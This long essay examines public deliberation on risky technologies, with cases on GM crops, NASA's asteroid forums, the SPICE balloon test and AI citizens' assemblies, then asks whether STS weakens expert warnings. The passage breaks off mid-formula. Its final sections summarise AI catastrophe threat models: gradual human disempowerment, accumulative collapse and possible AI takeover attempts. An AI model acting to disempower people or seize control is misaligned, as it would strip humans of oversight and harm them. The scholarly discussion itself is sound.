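Researchers from Cardiff University, the University of East Anglia and the Institute of Food Research spent a year studying the debate from behind the scenes. They called it innovative, but according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004), they also found that it had fallen short of its potential and overestimated the strength of opposition. People who attend meetings about GM crops usually have an opinion already, so the University of East Anglia commissioned a survey to learn what everyone else thought. Ipsos' *GM Food*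 describes the survey, in which interviewers questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,363 people at home just after the debate ended. By the evaluators' figures, 36% opposed the technology, 13% supported it and 39% were undecided.

The board was therefore right that opponents outnumbered supporters, by nearly three to one among people who took a side. But a minister who read only the official report would have thought that four-fifths of the country had made up its mind, when the largest group was undecided. The survey also found that 79% wanted organisations separate from government to regulate GM food, a more specific finding than general unease and one a minister could act on.

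In March 2004 the government announced that it would judge each crop separately. It turned down modified beet and oilseed rape but approved one type of maize in principle. Field trials had found that the way farmers grew the beet and rape was worse for wildlife than conventional farming, while the way they grew the maize was better. Those results explain why the government treated the crops differently, since critics at the public meetings had not singled out beet and rape. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks, saying that the government's conditions made it uneconomic. The public debate may have encouraged ministers to set strict conditions, but it did not determine which crops they approved.

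### Asteroids in Phoenix and Boston

Public deliberations on catastrophic risks are rare. NASA sponsored one in 2014 on its programme to find dangerous asteroids and bring a piece of one into orbit around the Moon. *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* (Farooque and Kessler, 2023) is an insider account. Mahmud Farooque coordinated ECAST, the network of universities, science museums and think tanks that ran the forums, and Jason Kessler was the NASA official who brought ECAST in. ECAST had three days to answer NASA's call for ideas and proposed a pilot costing under $200,000. Guston led the project for Arizona State University.

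*Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015) reports the forums' design and votes. ECAST advertised for participants and received 286 applications in Phoenix and 180 in Boston. It favoured groups underrepresented among the applicants, such as people over 65, and gave low priority to space enthusiasts and professionals, whose views NASA already knew. The 186 participants each received $100 and attended a one-day forum in one of the two cities. They watched a planetarium show and a short video on each topic, then talked in groups of six to eight with a trained facilitator. They could send questions to NASA experts, whose answers appeared on a screen for everyone, and they voted individually after the discussion.

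On detection, 88% wanted NASA to look for asteroids with telescopes in space, the most ambitious of three options. In the harder session on deflection, the groups worked through ten scenarios, such as a 10% chance that a "planet-killing" asteroid would hit the Earth in 20 years. They could choose evacuation and other civil defence, a spacecraft whose gravity would slowly pull the asteroid aside, a spacecraft that would crash into it, or a nuclear explosion. The nuclear option was the most common choice overall, although many people disliked it and accepted it only for a likely impact on the scale of a continent or larger. Some refused it even for a planet-killer. David Gamez, a participant in Phoenix, recalled that he had worried about fallout until others at his table asked whether that would stop him when millions of lives were at stake.

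The discussion changed some participants' views about who should be in charge. In the detection session, most people favoured an international partnership led by the United States. After working through the impact scenarios, more of them preferred an international consortium that included NASA. They had little enthusiasm for private industry. Another Phoenix participant, Sue Hakala, explained that a company might ask people on Earth what being saved was worth to them.

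NASA most urgently wanted advice on a choice between two missions. Option A would capture a whole asteroid about ten metres across, and Option B would pick a boulder off a much larger one. Overall, 76% of participants preferred B, mainly because they thought it would be more useful for defending the planet. But the figure was 91% in Boston and 62% in Phoenix, although both forums used the same videos and options. If NASA had paid for only one forum, the apparent strength of public support for B would have depended on which city it chose. Tomblin and colleagues warn against treating the votes as an estimate of American opinion, and stress the value of participants' reasons.

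NASA chose Option B in March 2015. Kessler says the votes were not among the formal criteria, but that the agency's leaders asked for a summary of them before deciding. Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, thinks public support was "maybe what pushed it over the threshold". He says he and his colleagues already considered B the more logical choice and expected the public to agree. The forums probably strengthened a preference NASA already had, though the evidence for even this effect comes from the memories of people who took part in the project. The government cancelled the programme in 2017.

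The forums are evidence against the idea that lay people dismiss unlikely catastrophes. Johnson recalled that the participants were disappointed to learn that NASA was doing so little about asteroids. But they were volunteers, and according to Gamez they had just heard music from the disaster film *Armageddon* in the planetarium, so their alarm may not have been typical.

### The SPICE stage gate

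Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) was a British project to study whether reflective particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet. It included an outdoor test in which engineers would fly a balloon about one kilometre up on a hose and spray some water. The water would not have affected the climate, and an ordinary risk assessment would have looked mainly at whether the balloon might break loose.

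The engineering research council nevertheless put the test through a stage gate, a point where researchers must meet set conditions before continuing. In June 2011 an independent panel judged the project against five conditions. The researchers had to show that they had managed the safety risks and complied with regulations. They also had to explain the project's purpose clearly to the public, examine how others might use the results, and find out what the public and interested groups thought. The panel was satisfied on the first two and asked for more work on the other three.

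The council postponed the test in September. Around the same time, dozens of campaign groups called on the government to cancel it because they saw it as a first step towards using the technology. The researchers called it off in May 2012. They cited the lack of international rules for such experiments and a patent application for similar equipment that people connected with the project had filed before it began. The computer modelling and laboratory work continued.

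Of these cases, SPICE is the clearest example of responsible innovation changing what researchers did. The questions that mattered were about purpose and ownership, and researchers could not answer them by showing that a water hose was safe. The public had a smaller part in the outcome than the experts and campaigners. In workshops that Nick Pidgeon and colleagues ran, most participants were willing to let the balloon fly, but few were comfortable with the idea of one day using the technology. The best-known account of the stage gate is by Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, two of whom had helped to design or run it.

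### Citizens' assemblies on artificial intelligence

Organisers of citizens' assemblies choose members by lot to avoid the self-selection of an open meeting, but they only partly succeed. In November 2025, for example, the EPFL AI Center, part of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, held an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva. According to the centre's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected residents. Of these, 734 filled in a questionnaire and 177 offered to give up four days. The organisers then chose 40 members from the volunteers in a weighted draw.

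Graduates made up 44% of the people who filled in the questionnaire, 49% of those who volunteered, and 37.5% of the members chosen by the weighted draw. People on the political right made up 11% of respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8% of members. A bigger gap came earlier, when nine in ten of the people invited did not answer, so the organisers could not tell what they thought.

The members spent the first weekend hearing from experts and two national politicians, then sorted their concerns into eight groups, which they cut to five. They agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a levy on providers whose products cause lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and a task force on cybercrime.

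None of the proposals mentions catastrophic risk, although 63% of respondents to the questionnaire had been very or extremely worried that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI also made up 21% of all answers about priorities for Swiss policy, which means about 40% of respondents chose it, since each could give two answers. The closest the members came to the subject was in their preamble, which called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on its power to make decisions by itself. They may have thought loss of control unlikely, beyond the reach of Swiss law, or less pressing than jobs and scams. The report does not record the discussions that would show which explanation is right.

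By the end, the members on average saw AI more favourably than before. The participants in GM Nation? had become less favourable towards GM technology, so deliberation can either ease or increase people's concerns.

Belgium had held a similar panel between February and April 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. The panel's 60 members were drawn from 16,000 invitations, Agence Europe (2024) reported. They put a poem by one member at the front of *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), which the presidency published. The poem compares AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom, and warns that "the genie is out of the bottle". Just after the poem, the panel says more mildly that AI can be a cause for alarm but also inspiring, "as is the case with all technologies".

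Assemblies with such a broad remit have to divide a few days between schools, work, copyright and other topics. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) instead proposes a global assembly to consider only how fast companies should develop the most powerful AI systems.

### Who sets the question, and who answers it

Critics complain that sponsors decide what the public may discuss, and NASA's forums support this complaint. In the summer of 2014, ECAST's social scientists drafted broad questions about the asteroid programme. NASA managers took the questions as an attack on the mission, which was already controversial among scientists. Kessler's team then decided to discuss how NASA should capture an asteroid but not why. Participants could choose between Options A and B, but nobody asked them whether either was worth the money.

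Farooque and Kessler reply that because NASA helped to design the forums, it could time them to inform a decision it had to make, and its experts took the results seriously. This is a fair defence as long as the organisers do not present the answer to the narrow question as public support for the whole programme.

In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) describe observing the sessions of the Belgian panel and of a European Commission panel on virtual worlds. They argue that the organisers framed both so that members would end up supporting existing policy, which they think large technology companies had already shaped. They concede that citizens may sincerely agree with a government. The Belgian report's call for heavy investment in European AI fits their argument. But the report also takes positions that large technology companies would be unlikely to take. It describes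 the dominance of a few companies, naming OpenAI, as a possible danger to democracy, and it suggests a robot tax to pay for retraining.

The Swiss assembly could also be suspected of bias, because its hosts ran an AI centre and one of its proposals asks for lasting public funding of AI research, with EPFL as the first example. The members noticed no bias and rated the EPFL team's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. They may also have shared the wider public's trust in universities. In the survey, 57% of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies.

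The small number of participants is a problem for the democratic argument in particular. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart quote, writes that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many". People who did not take part did not choose the 40 or 60 members and cannot vote them out, so they have little reason to defer to them. Tomblin and colleagues would reply that a forum is not meant to replace a vote or a poll, and that its value lies in the reasons people give after learning about a subject. This reply is persuasive for the epistemic argument, since a good reason from a single participant can improve a decision. The democratic argument remains weaker, and most of the legitimacy still has to come from an elected parliament.

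Participation also rarely changes decisions. Farooque says other American agencies have since paid for much larger exercises than NASA's but have not used them to decide anything about their programmes. The Belgian foreign ministry said its panel's vision would inform Belgian and European policy, but the presidency had finished negotiating the EU's AI Act before the panel reported. In its press release, *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, the presidency admitted that the act did not fully match the members' concerns. Wynne, who had studied the Cumbrian farmers, had complained in 2004 that most of the official commitment to public engagement was "something of a mirage".

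Practitioners mostly blame the institutions. The forums ended when Kessler lost his budget, his mandate to try unusual partnerships and the support of NASA's leaders. He wants technical agencies to set up permanent offices for such work. A 2026 report from Edinburgh similarly recommends a standing citizens' assembly on AI for the United Kingdom, according to DDI's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. Farooque is less sure, because a network inside the government might have more influence but one outside it is freer to ask questions that officials dislike.

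Marxist critics say that such reforms miss the main obstacle, which is that companies own most of the technology and have to make a profit. They expect companies to reject a panel's advice whenever following it would cost them much money, and argue that the public can control technology only through democratic planning of the economy. Other scholars of engagement reply that a well-run panel can raise questions of ownership and profit. The Belgian and Swiss members did so when they proposed taxes on automation, though neither panel had the power to impose them.

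The cases suggest that participation has most effect where a public body controls the money. The Danish parliament could leave modified animals out of a research programme it was funding, and a British research council could hold back a balloon test it was funding. In the GM case, the government controlled only the licence, and Bayer decided on commercial grounds whether British farmers could plant the one crop the government had approved.

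## Does it weaken expert warnings?

Public panels are meant to take some authority away from experts. Critics of STS fear that the field also takes away authority that experts should keep, because people who learn that society shapes scientific knowledge may stop trusting scientists who warn of a danger, and so discount the warning in what they believe or do.

### From social shaping to disbelief

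The argument that co-production weakens expert warnings has three steps. Society shapes what people know about a danger. Knowledge shaped by society reflects the people who made it. So a warning based on that knowledge deserves less belief.

Miller's history of the climate panel supports the claim about shaping. Knowledge also reflects its makers, in the modest sense that training, funding and institutions affect which questions scientists ask and how they report the answers. But this would weaken a warning only if the warning reflected nothing else. A thermometer reading, for example, depends on the temperature as well as on the choice of scale and where the instrument was hung.

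Another problem with the argument is that it would discredit reassurances as well as warnings, since both come from committees and laboratories. Anyone who doubts a warning for this reason has to doubt the manufacturer's safety study too.

Whether co-production weakens an expert warning depends on how the institution issuing it affects the connection between the danger and the warning. As an invented example, suppose that one in five new chemicals is dangerous and that a government could set up any of three committees to judge them. The first is an ordinary committee that warns about 90% of the dangerous chemicals and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 100 chemicals, it would issue 26 warnings, 18 of them correct, so a chemical it warns about has a 69% chance of being dangerous. Members of the second committee get more funding when they raise an alarm. The third can issue a warning only if the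 manufacturers' representatives agree.

| Committee | Warns if dangerous | Warns if safe | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| Rewarded for alarm | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Needs manufacturers' consent | 60% | 2% | 88% | 9% |

All three committees are equally social, yet their warnings deserve very different levels of confidence. Learning how a committee works is therefore a reason to change one's confidence in its warnings, which may mean raising it. A committee's silence needs the same scrutiny as its warnings. The committee that needs the manufacturers' consent gives the most credible warnings, but a chemical it does not warn about is about three times as likely to be dangerous as one the ordinary committee does not warn about.

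Most constructivists describe their approach as a method for studying belief. *A Constructive Deconstruction of Deconstructionists* (Schneider, 2001) quotes the historian Paul Edwards's explanation of this method. People have believed many things that later turned out to be false, so the truth of a claim cannot by itself explain why people believe it. The analyst sets aside the question of truth and looks for the same kinds of cause behind true and false beliefs. STS scholars call this symmetry. Setting the question aside during a study gives the analyst no reason to deny afterwards that a claim is true.

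Few scholars in the field defend the claim that nature places no limits on belief, which would mean that a warning reflects only its makers. Some have made it, including Harry Collins, who once wrote that the natural world "in no way constrains what is believed to be". Sudall (2022) quotes this line against the field in *Constructive Critique*. Barry Barnes, one of the founders of the approach, attributed such impressions to "over-enthusiastic sociological analysis", and Edwards thinks the belief that agreement literally creates reality borders on the insane. Jasanoff told Iqbal that studying construction "is not at all about the denial of reality".

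### *Risk and Culture*

*Risk and Culture* (1982), by the British anthropologist Mary Douglas and the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, explained environmental alarm by how people organise themselves. Nobody can worry about every danger, so each society has to choose which ones to worry about. The Lele of central Africa suffered from fevers, tuberculosis, leprosy and much else, but they worried mainly about lightning, barrenness and bronchitis, which they blamed on the misconduct of particular people.

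Douglas and Wildavsky then asked why so many Americans had come to fear pollution and nuclear power. They pointed to the growth of voluntary groups that resembled religious sects. A campaign group can't pay its members as a company does or order them to stay as an army does, and they may leave at any time. If the members believe that large, corrupt organisations are causing a hidden and irreversible danger, they have a reason to stay.

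Critics charged that Douglas and Wildavsky's *Risk and Culture* dismissed real hazards. Winner reviewed it for the New York Times under the headline "Pollution as Delusion". The charge has some force, because asbestos damages people's lungs whatever group they belong to, and *Risk and Culture* contains far more about why environmentalists were afraid than about the toxicology of what they feared.

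Douglas later answered that the dangers were only too real and that her theory concerned how people turn them into politics. On this reading, the book gives no reason to lower the estimate of any hazard. A group that needs an enemy may exaggerate a leak, but it may also find one that the factory's owners did not want to look for, so someone still has to test the water. Writers who explain one side's fears during a dispute and leave the testing to others will sound as if they are debunking those fears, whether they mean to or not.

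### What Demeritt found in the climate models

In *The Construction of Global Warming and the Politics of Science* (2001), David Demeritt, a geographer at King's College London, tried to study the making of a warning without debunking it. He borrowed the philosopher Ian Hacking's distinction between using the idea of construction to refute a claim, by trying to show that people came to believe it by mistake, and using it to unmask a claim, by showing which choices went into it and what it leaves out. A critic can unmask a claim without thinking it false. Demeritt accepted that the planet was warming and meant only to unmask the claim.

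Demeritt spent a year and a half working alongside climate scientists at Canada's environment ministry, focusing on their computer models. Models that joined the atmosphere to the ocean tended to drift into an unrealistic climate even without added carbon dioxide. Many modellers stopped the drift by adding or removing heat and moisture at the sea surface, a practice called flux adjustment. Demeritt argued that this hid errors and made the models look more credible to policymakers. He thought modellers tolerated it partly because they believed policymakers needed long-range projections, and that policymakers asked for such projections because modellers seemed able to supply them.

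Demeritt found a different problem in how modellers handled extremes. Until the late 1990s they mostly tested whether a model reproduced average conditions. The resulting models were more stable than the real climate, which, according to ice cores and similar records, had sometimes changed abruptly. Scientists had published papers in 1985 and 1987 on the possibility of abrupt change, but the IPCC played it down for about a decade. If Demeritt is right, the modellers' shared idea of sensible planning made the official warning too mild.

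Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford who had refereed the article, published a reply. He readily agreed that a climate assessment is a social construction, but asked, "So what?" He wanted to know how, if at all, this had changed the answers, and whether any other procedure would have produced more credible ones. He also objected that Demeritt had no evidence that anyone had concealed the problem with flux adjustment. He said that modellers mentioned it constantly, and that politicians had told him dozens of times that so many caveats made it hard to win support for strong action.

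Demeritt and Schneider also disagreed about why the IPCC preferred models to studies of past warm periods. Demeritt suspected that scientific merit was not the only reason. Schneider replied that no past period combined today's greenhouse gases, industrial haze and changes in land use, so studies of the past could test models but not replace them.

Anyone who doubts a finding because people shaped it has to show that their influence changed the result. Schneider was asking for that missing evidence. The effect can be checked for flux adjustment, which climate sceptics cited as a major reason to dismiss the projections. By 2001 some newer models could run for several centuries without it, and models without it still projected warming.

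Schneider agreed with Demeritt that scientists should present their findings as the best they can do for the moment and help the public understand how they reach them. In his reply, *Science and the Understanding of Science*, Demeritt (2001) welcomed their broad agreement on the need for more open discussion. Geographers have continued to read the original article, and Hulme (2022), in *'Classics in human geography'*, counts nearly 1,000 citations of it.

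### Did climate sceptics borrow the argument?

In *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?*, Latour (2004), who had done as much as anyone to found the field, asked whether he had been wrong to do so. He quoted the Republican strategist Frank Luntz, who advised his party to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue" while conceding that the scientific debate was closing against the party's position. Latour had spent years showing how uncertain facts are while scientists are still making them. He now feared that "dangerous extremists" were using the same argument to destroy evidence that could save lives.

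He remained a constructivist, but he wanted scholars to move closer to the facts. They were skilled at describing how people make knowledge, and he wanted them to use that skill to protect good knowledge as well as to debunk bad.

But Luntz's advice does not depend on constructivism. It works on voters who expect science to be certain and so take any remaining doubt as a reason to wait. A voter who had read Latour would expect doubts in every science and would not find these unusual.

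Demeritt (2006), in *Science studies, climate change and the prospects for constructivist critique*, reports that climate sceptics mostly appealed to "sound science". In one Senate speech, James Inhofe of Oklahoma suggested that global warming was a hoax and demanded policy free of any political agenda. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank, challenged a federal climate assessment in court, arguing that scientists must verify a hypothesis by observation before it counts as a fact. Both assumed that proper science contains no contestable judgement, which constructivists deny. Demeritt finds "no substantive connections" between scholars of science and the sceptics close to the Bush administration, although he admits that some of their arguments look alike.

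They look most alike in the dispute over the "hockey stick", a graph of average temperatures in the northern hemisphere over the past thousand years. Thermometer records don't go back that far, so Michael Mann and his colleagues combined tree rings, ice cores, corals and lake sediments, and had to decide how to calibrate them against one another. In 2005 Stephen McIntyre, a former mining engineer, and the economist Ross McKitrick claimed that Mann's statistical method tended to produce hockey-stick shapes even from random data. Joe Barton, who chaired a committee of the House of Representatives, then wrote to Mann's team demanding details of all the research funding they had ever received.

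A scholar of science could have asked about the same choices and money. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council examined the methods. It had high confidence that recent decades were the warmest for 400 years and less confidence in comparisons with the centuries before 1600. Scrutiny therefore confirmed part of the claim and weakened another part. It had almost no effect on the forecast of future warming, which rests mainly on the physics of greenhouse gases and on the models. Politicians who treated the whole warning as dependent on the graph were therefore mistaken, and they would have made the same mistake without any theory of social construction.

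### Who should settle a technical question?

Collins and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans thought scholars in the field had left themselves unable to explain why such critics should carry less weight than climatologists. Their 2002 "third wave" article divided the field's history into three periods. In the first wave, until the 1960s, scholars took the authority of scientists for granted and tried to explain their success. In the second, constructivists showed that logic and experiment alone do not settle scientific and technical debates. This helped solve what Collins and Evans call the "problem of legitimacy", since it gave the public grounds to take part in decisions. But it created a "problem of extension", because nobody could say where participation in technical judgement should stop.

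They wanted a third wave of research that would base participation in technical discussions on expertise, with or without a diploma. They distinguished contributory expertise, enough to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, enough to discuss that work competently with those who do it. The Cumbrian farmers had contributory expertise in hill sheep and so belonged in the technical discussion. A physicist with no experience of climate research would have no special standing in a technical argument about climate.

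More than 17,000 people signed the Oregon petition, which declared that there was no convincing evidence that greenhouse gases would cause catastrophic heating, and Inhofe cited it in the Senate. Its organiser, Frederick Seitz, had once been president of the National Academy of Sciences, but his field was solid-state physics. Demeritt points out that most signatories had no special competence in the question either. On Collins and Evans's view, these signatories had the same right as other citizens to oppose a carbon tax, but their number added nothing to the evidence about the climate.

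In their 2003 replies, Jasanoff and Wynne objected that somebody has to choose the question before anyone can tell which experts are relevant, and that this choice already involves values. Jasanoff sees public participation as a way to test how experts have framed an issue as well as to supply missing knowledge. In 2005, for example, Robert May, president of the Royal Society, urged the G8 leaders to work towards a "scientifically-determined target" for greenhouse gases. Climatologists can estimate the effects of each concentration, but they cannot determine how much damage is too much. Britain's environment minister raised the same doubt that year.

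This is a good objection to leaving all climate policy to climatologists, but it does not justify the petition. Once people have agreed to ask whether human emissions are warming the planet, the signatures of engineers and physicians are very weak evidence about the answer. Collins and Evans can therefore keep their rule for technical answers, as long as others can help choose the questions. In practice, choosing questions and answering them often overlap, as they did in the IPCC's unequal values for human lives.

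Demeritt also warns against leaning too heavily on experts. When politicians present a policy as something that science requires, their opponents have a motive to attack the science, since they can then defeat the policy without discussing its merits. If he is right, the idea that science is pure and certain has done more than constructivism to expose climate warnings to attack. He illustrates this with the American debate but does not measure the effect.

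### The "post-truth" dispute

The argument returned after the Brexit referendum and the election of Donald Trump, when Oxford Dictionaries made "post-truth" its word of the year for 2016. Sergio Sismondo, who edited the journal Social Studies of Science, denied that the field had helped bring about post-truth politics. He pointed out that constructivists had shown how much equipment, effort and checking it takes to make knowledge, none of which a Twitter account provides. Collins, Evans and Martin Weinel answered that symmetry, and the attempts to democratise science that it had inspired, do invite scepticism about experts. Their point was about what the ideas imply, so it can be true even if no voter has heard of them.

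In *No funeral bells* (2017), Jasanoff and Hilton Simmet reject the idea that politics used to rest on agreed facts. American companies had complained about the government's expertise since the New Deal, and from the late 1970s they repeatedly accused federal agencies of letting politics contaminate science. Jasanoff and Simmet argue that facts in public life always carry values, because someone decides which problems deserve study and each country tests the results by its own civic epistemology. An official who calls a matter factual also takes it out of democratic debate, and the accepted facts influence the future people imagine for their country.

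They want citizens to ask who made a claim, for whose purposes, on what authority and with what evidence. They also want citizens to ask who could criticise the claim, how opposing views could get a hearing, and how the people involved settled their disagreements. These are sensible questions to ask about a warning, and the answers need not weaken it. The climate panel's peer review and government approval would provide good answers to several of them, while the answers for the Oregon petition would be much weaker.

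Jasanoff and Simmet are less convincing on what to do once a warning has passed scrutiny. They criticise Scott Pruitt, who was then dismantling environmental rules as head of the Environmental Protection Agency, for ignoring decades of research. They also criticise the campaigner Bill McKibben, who had cited record heat and shrinking sea ice, for leaving too little room for debate about what people value. They want "greater parity" between the findings of climate science and the experience of people whose working lives are hard. Governments could pursue this without doubting the science, but if they wait for a fuller conversation while emissions accumulate, they are acting less on the warning, and Jasanoff and Simmet do not account for the harm that delay causes. They do speak well of precaution, meaning action to limit a serious possible harm before its probability or mechanism is established.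 A government could therefore act early and hold the conversation at the same time.

In 2022 Edward Sudall, a British civil servant with a degree in STS, made a broader attack, accusing Latour of supporting think tanks that deny climate change and Jasanoff of embracing the post-truth turn. Neither charge fits the essays of 2004 and 2017. Latour complained that it burned his tongue to say global warming is a fact "whether you like it or not", and he clearly thought he should be able to say it.

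Sudall is more persuasive about physical causes. In Jack Stilgoe's account of the British controversy over mobile phones, companies, regulators and citizens all help produce the uncertainty about radiation. Sudall replies that the radiation is a cause too, and that it does no harm at the levels phones emit. He says STS scholars give such evidence too little weight and treat it as one position in a negotiation. Co-production does not require this, but a scholar who spends years interviewing the parties and never assesses the measurements can easily leave that impression. However, the phone case concerns a reassurance rather than a warning, so if Stilgoe's approach affected anyone's beliefs, it probably made them more worried.

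Sudall also argues that there is no time for deliberation in an emergency. He believes people in liberal countries would have voted against wearing masks in early 2020, although surgeons and people in countries with experience of similar viruses knew the value of masks. He cites a ranking by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, in which countries with very different political systems handled the pandemic well. The ranking suggests that public deliberation was not necessary for success, but it cannot show that constructivist ideas made any country do worse.

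### Evidence that people believed less

Very little evidence links academic constructivism to a fall in belief in any particular warning. Latour himself says he has "not exactly facts" but clues and nagging doubts. These include a newspaper editorial, a bestseller claiming that no plane hit the Pentagon, and a neighbour in his village who thought him naive for believing that terrorists had attacked the United States. These examples show that distrust was common, but not that it came from universities.

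The timing also counts against a large effect. *From chicken little to Dr. Pangloss* describes how climate scientists came to agree in the early 1980s that carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by 2–3°C by the middle of the next century and raise the sea by at least 70 centimetres. An American committee led by the physicist William Nierenberg, which produced the Academy's calmer report of 1983, then challenged that consensus. Nierenberg did not need sociologists' arguments to play down the warning.

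Comparing countries gives a rougher test of academic influence. Constructivist studies of science were at least as strong in Britain and France as in the United States, but in 2001 Demeritt found that paid climate scepticism was largely confined to American politics. The countries differ in many other ways, including the power of their fossil fuel companies, so the comparison makes a strong academic influence less likely but doesn't rule it out. It is also unclear whether trust in experts had collapsed by the time people began to speak of post-truth. Jasanoff and Simmet cite a 2016 British poll in which 85% of people wanted politicians to consult professionals and experts on difficult decisions.

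Industry campaigns are much better documented. The American Petroleum Institute helped pay for a 2003 study that disputed Mann's hockey stick graph, and publicised the study in press releases. The White House then wanted a federal report on the environment to cite the study instead of the graph. It is less clear how many people the campaigners persuaded.

The most direct known use of STS against scientific authority concerned the teaching of evolution, not an expert warning. In 2005 the sociologist Steve Fuller testified for the school board of Dover, Pennsylvania, which wanted biology pupils to hear about intelligent design. The judge ruled against the board. STS could still affect trust in expert warnings, because ideas can spread slowly through teaching and journalism and leave few documents. Researchers could test this by asking students how far they trust a set of warnings before and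 after an STS course, and comparing the change with that of students on other courses.

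## Does society's ability to respond make catastrophe less likely?

People can believe everything scientists say about a danger and still discount the warning because they expect society to act before the worst happens. The US National Academy of Sciences relied on this expectation in its calm 1983 climate report. Co-production seems to support the expectation. If technology and society develop together, a forecast that projects a technology decades ahead but assumes today's laws and habits is likely to be wrong about both the technology and society.

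The argument is that catastrophe scenarios are improbable because they extrapolate a technology while assuming that society stands still, whereas real societies respond to threats. Its fullest statement is Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises scenarios about artificial intelligence. Jedlička argues at length that these scenarios neglect society and that societies respond, but he is more cautious about concluding that the scenarios are improbable.

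### Two scenarios of slow decline

In most accounts of an AI catastrophe, a system far more capable than people suddenly takes control. Jedlička focuses on accounts in which people lose control gradually, over many years.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this gradual disempowerment. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human participation. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers, for example, has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and reasonably content.

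Kulveit and colleagues argue that both kinds of influence weaken as AI systems take over more of the work and the thinking. Losses in one area can also cause losses in another. For example, a company that has replaced its staff might spend some of the savings on lobbying for laws that make it easier to replace people. People could eventually lose all real influence for good, even though they still had the vote and no machine had seized power. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe.

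Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, caused by one abrupt event, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until a shock brings it down. She uses a thought experiment set in 2040 to show how harms that each look survivable could combine. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint recovery, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

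### How people change the forecast

Jedlička thinks such scenarios are still "essentially technologically deterministic", even though they discuss politics and the economy. His clearest example is a different model, in which AI systems improve themselves without limit. Ishizaki and Sugiyama, who developed it, say it assumes "no external disruptions" other than scarce resources. The model doesn't include events such as strikes or new laws, so they cannot affect its result.

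He wants forecasters to include what he calls social mechanisms, the recurring ways in which people and institutions change what a technology does. One is interpretation, because people act on what they believe is happening. A rumour that a solvent bank is about to fail can make customers withdraw their money and ruin it. Similarly, if a company lays off staff after bad business decisions and the public blames AI, the anger at AI may still have political effects.

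How people interpret a technology can lead them to take organised action. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of something similar in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data, and the American screenwriters' campaign for rules on AI in 2023. The workers now at risk are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. He also expects an opposing bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or investments depend on the industry.

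AI is unlikely to spread in the same way everywhere because institutions differ. The European Union's tradition of social protection may soften the effects of job losses, while the Chinese government can control both the technology and what people hear about it. Early decisions can also be locked in for a long time. In 1846 the British parliament settled a dispute between railway companies by law, choosing a gauge that the United States later adopted.

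The last mechanism is psychological. Jedlička cites a study in which children became attached within days to robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. People who grow up with such companions might defend them politically, while others might rebel because they feel machines limit their freedom.

Jedlička combines these mechanisms in the idea of a social singularity. A technological singularity is a supposed threshold at which AI development brings a sudden break with the past, for instance because AI systems begin to improve themselves very quickly. A social singularity is a break in social life that people cause because they expect that threshold. The reaction has to be powerful enough to redirect AI itself, so ordinary protest or slow regulation would not count. For example, voters who believed that machines were about to replace them might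 elect a government that shut down the largest data centres, in which case the expected technology would have transformed politics without ever existing.

Negative feedback is a response that counteracts the trend that provoked it. Jedlička says that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only positive feedback, which strengthens a trend. This is not quite fair to Kasirzadeh, who describes citizens resisting surveillance, allows for temporary recoveries, and asks when negative feedback could no longer contain a crisis. But in her account, resistance often makes things worse because governments respond with more surveillance. She and Jedlička therefore disagree more about how often people's responses would help than about whether people would respond.

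### Does an unlikely story mean an unlikely catastrophe?

Jedlička concludes that AI futures are "less likely to unfold in the smooth manner" that the gradual scenarios anticipate. This is plausible, but it is a claim about particular scenarios, and any detailed scenario is improbable. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%. The chance of some catastrophe could still be much higher, because there may be many other ways to reach one.

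The mechanisms he describes add some of these dangers. He expects conflict, possibly violent, within and between countries. A failed uprising could strengthen the people in power and delay change for decades. Society might also ignore the warnings, or follow the gradual scenarios for years before unrest suddenly broke out. He does not rule out attempts by AI systems to take over, which could happen regardless of public debate. So he supports the first two steps of the argument but not the third, that catastrophe is improbable.

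The historical evidence adds little support to the argument. Jedlička uses past cases to illustrate patterns and does not count how often resistance changed the outcome. He accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Their case shows that people resist a technology that threatens them, but not that resistance works.

### How much protection a response can give

A simple formula shows how far an expected response should lower an estimate of risk. Let r be the chance of an effective response, meaning one strong enough to change the course of the technology. Let p0 be the risk of catastrophe with that response and p1 the risk without it. The total risk is then:

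r × p0 + (1 − r) × p1

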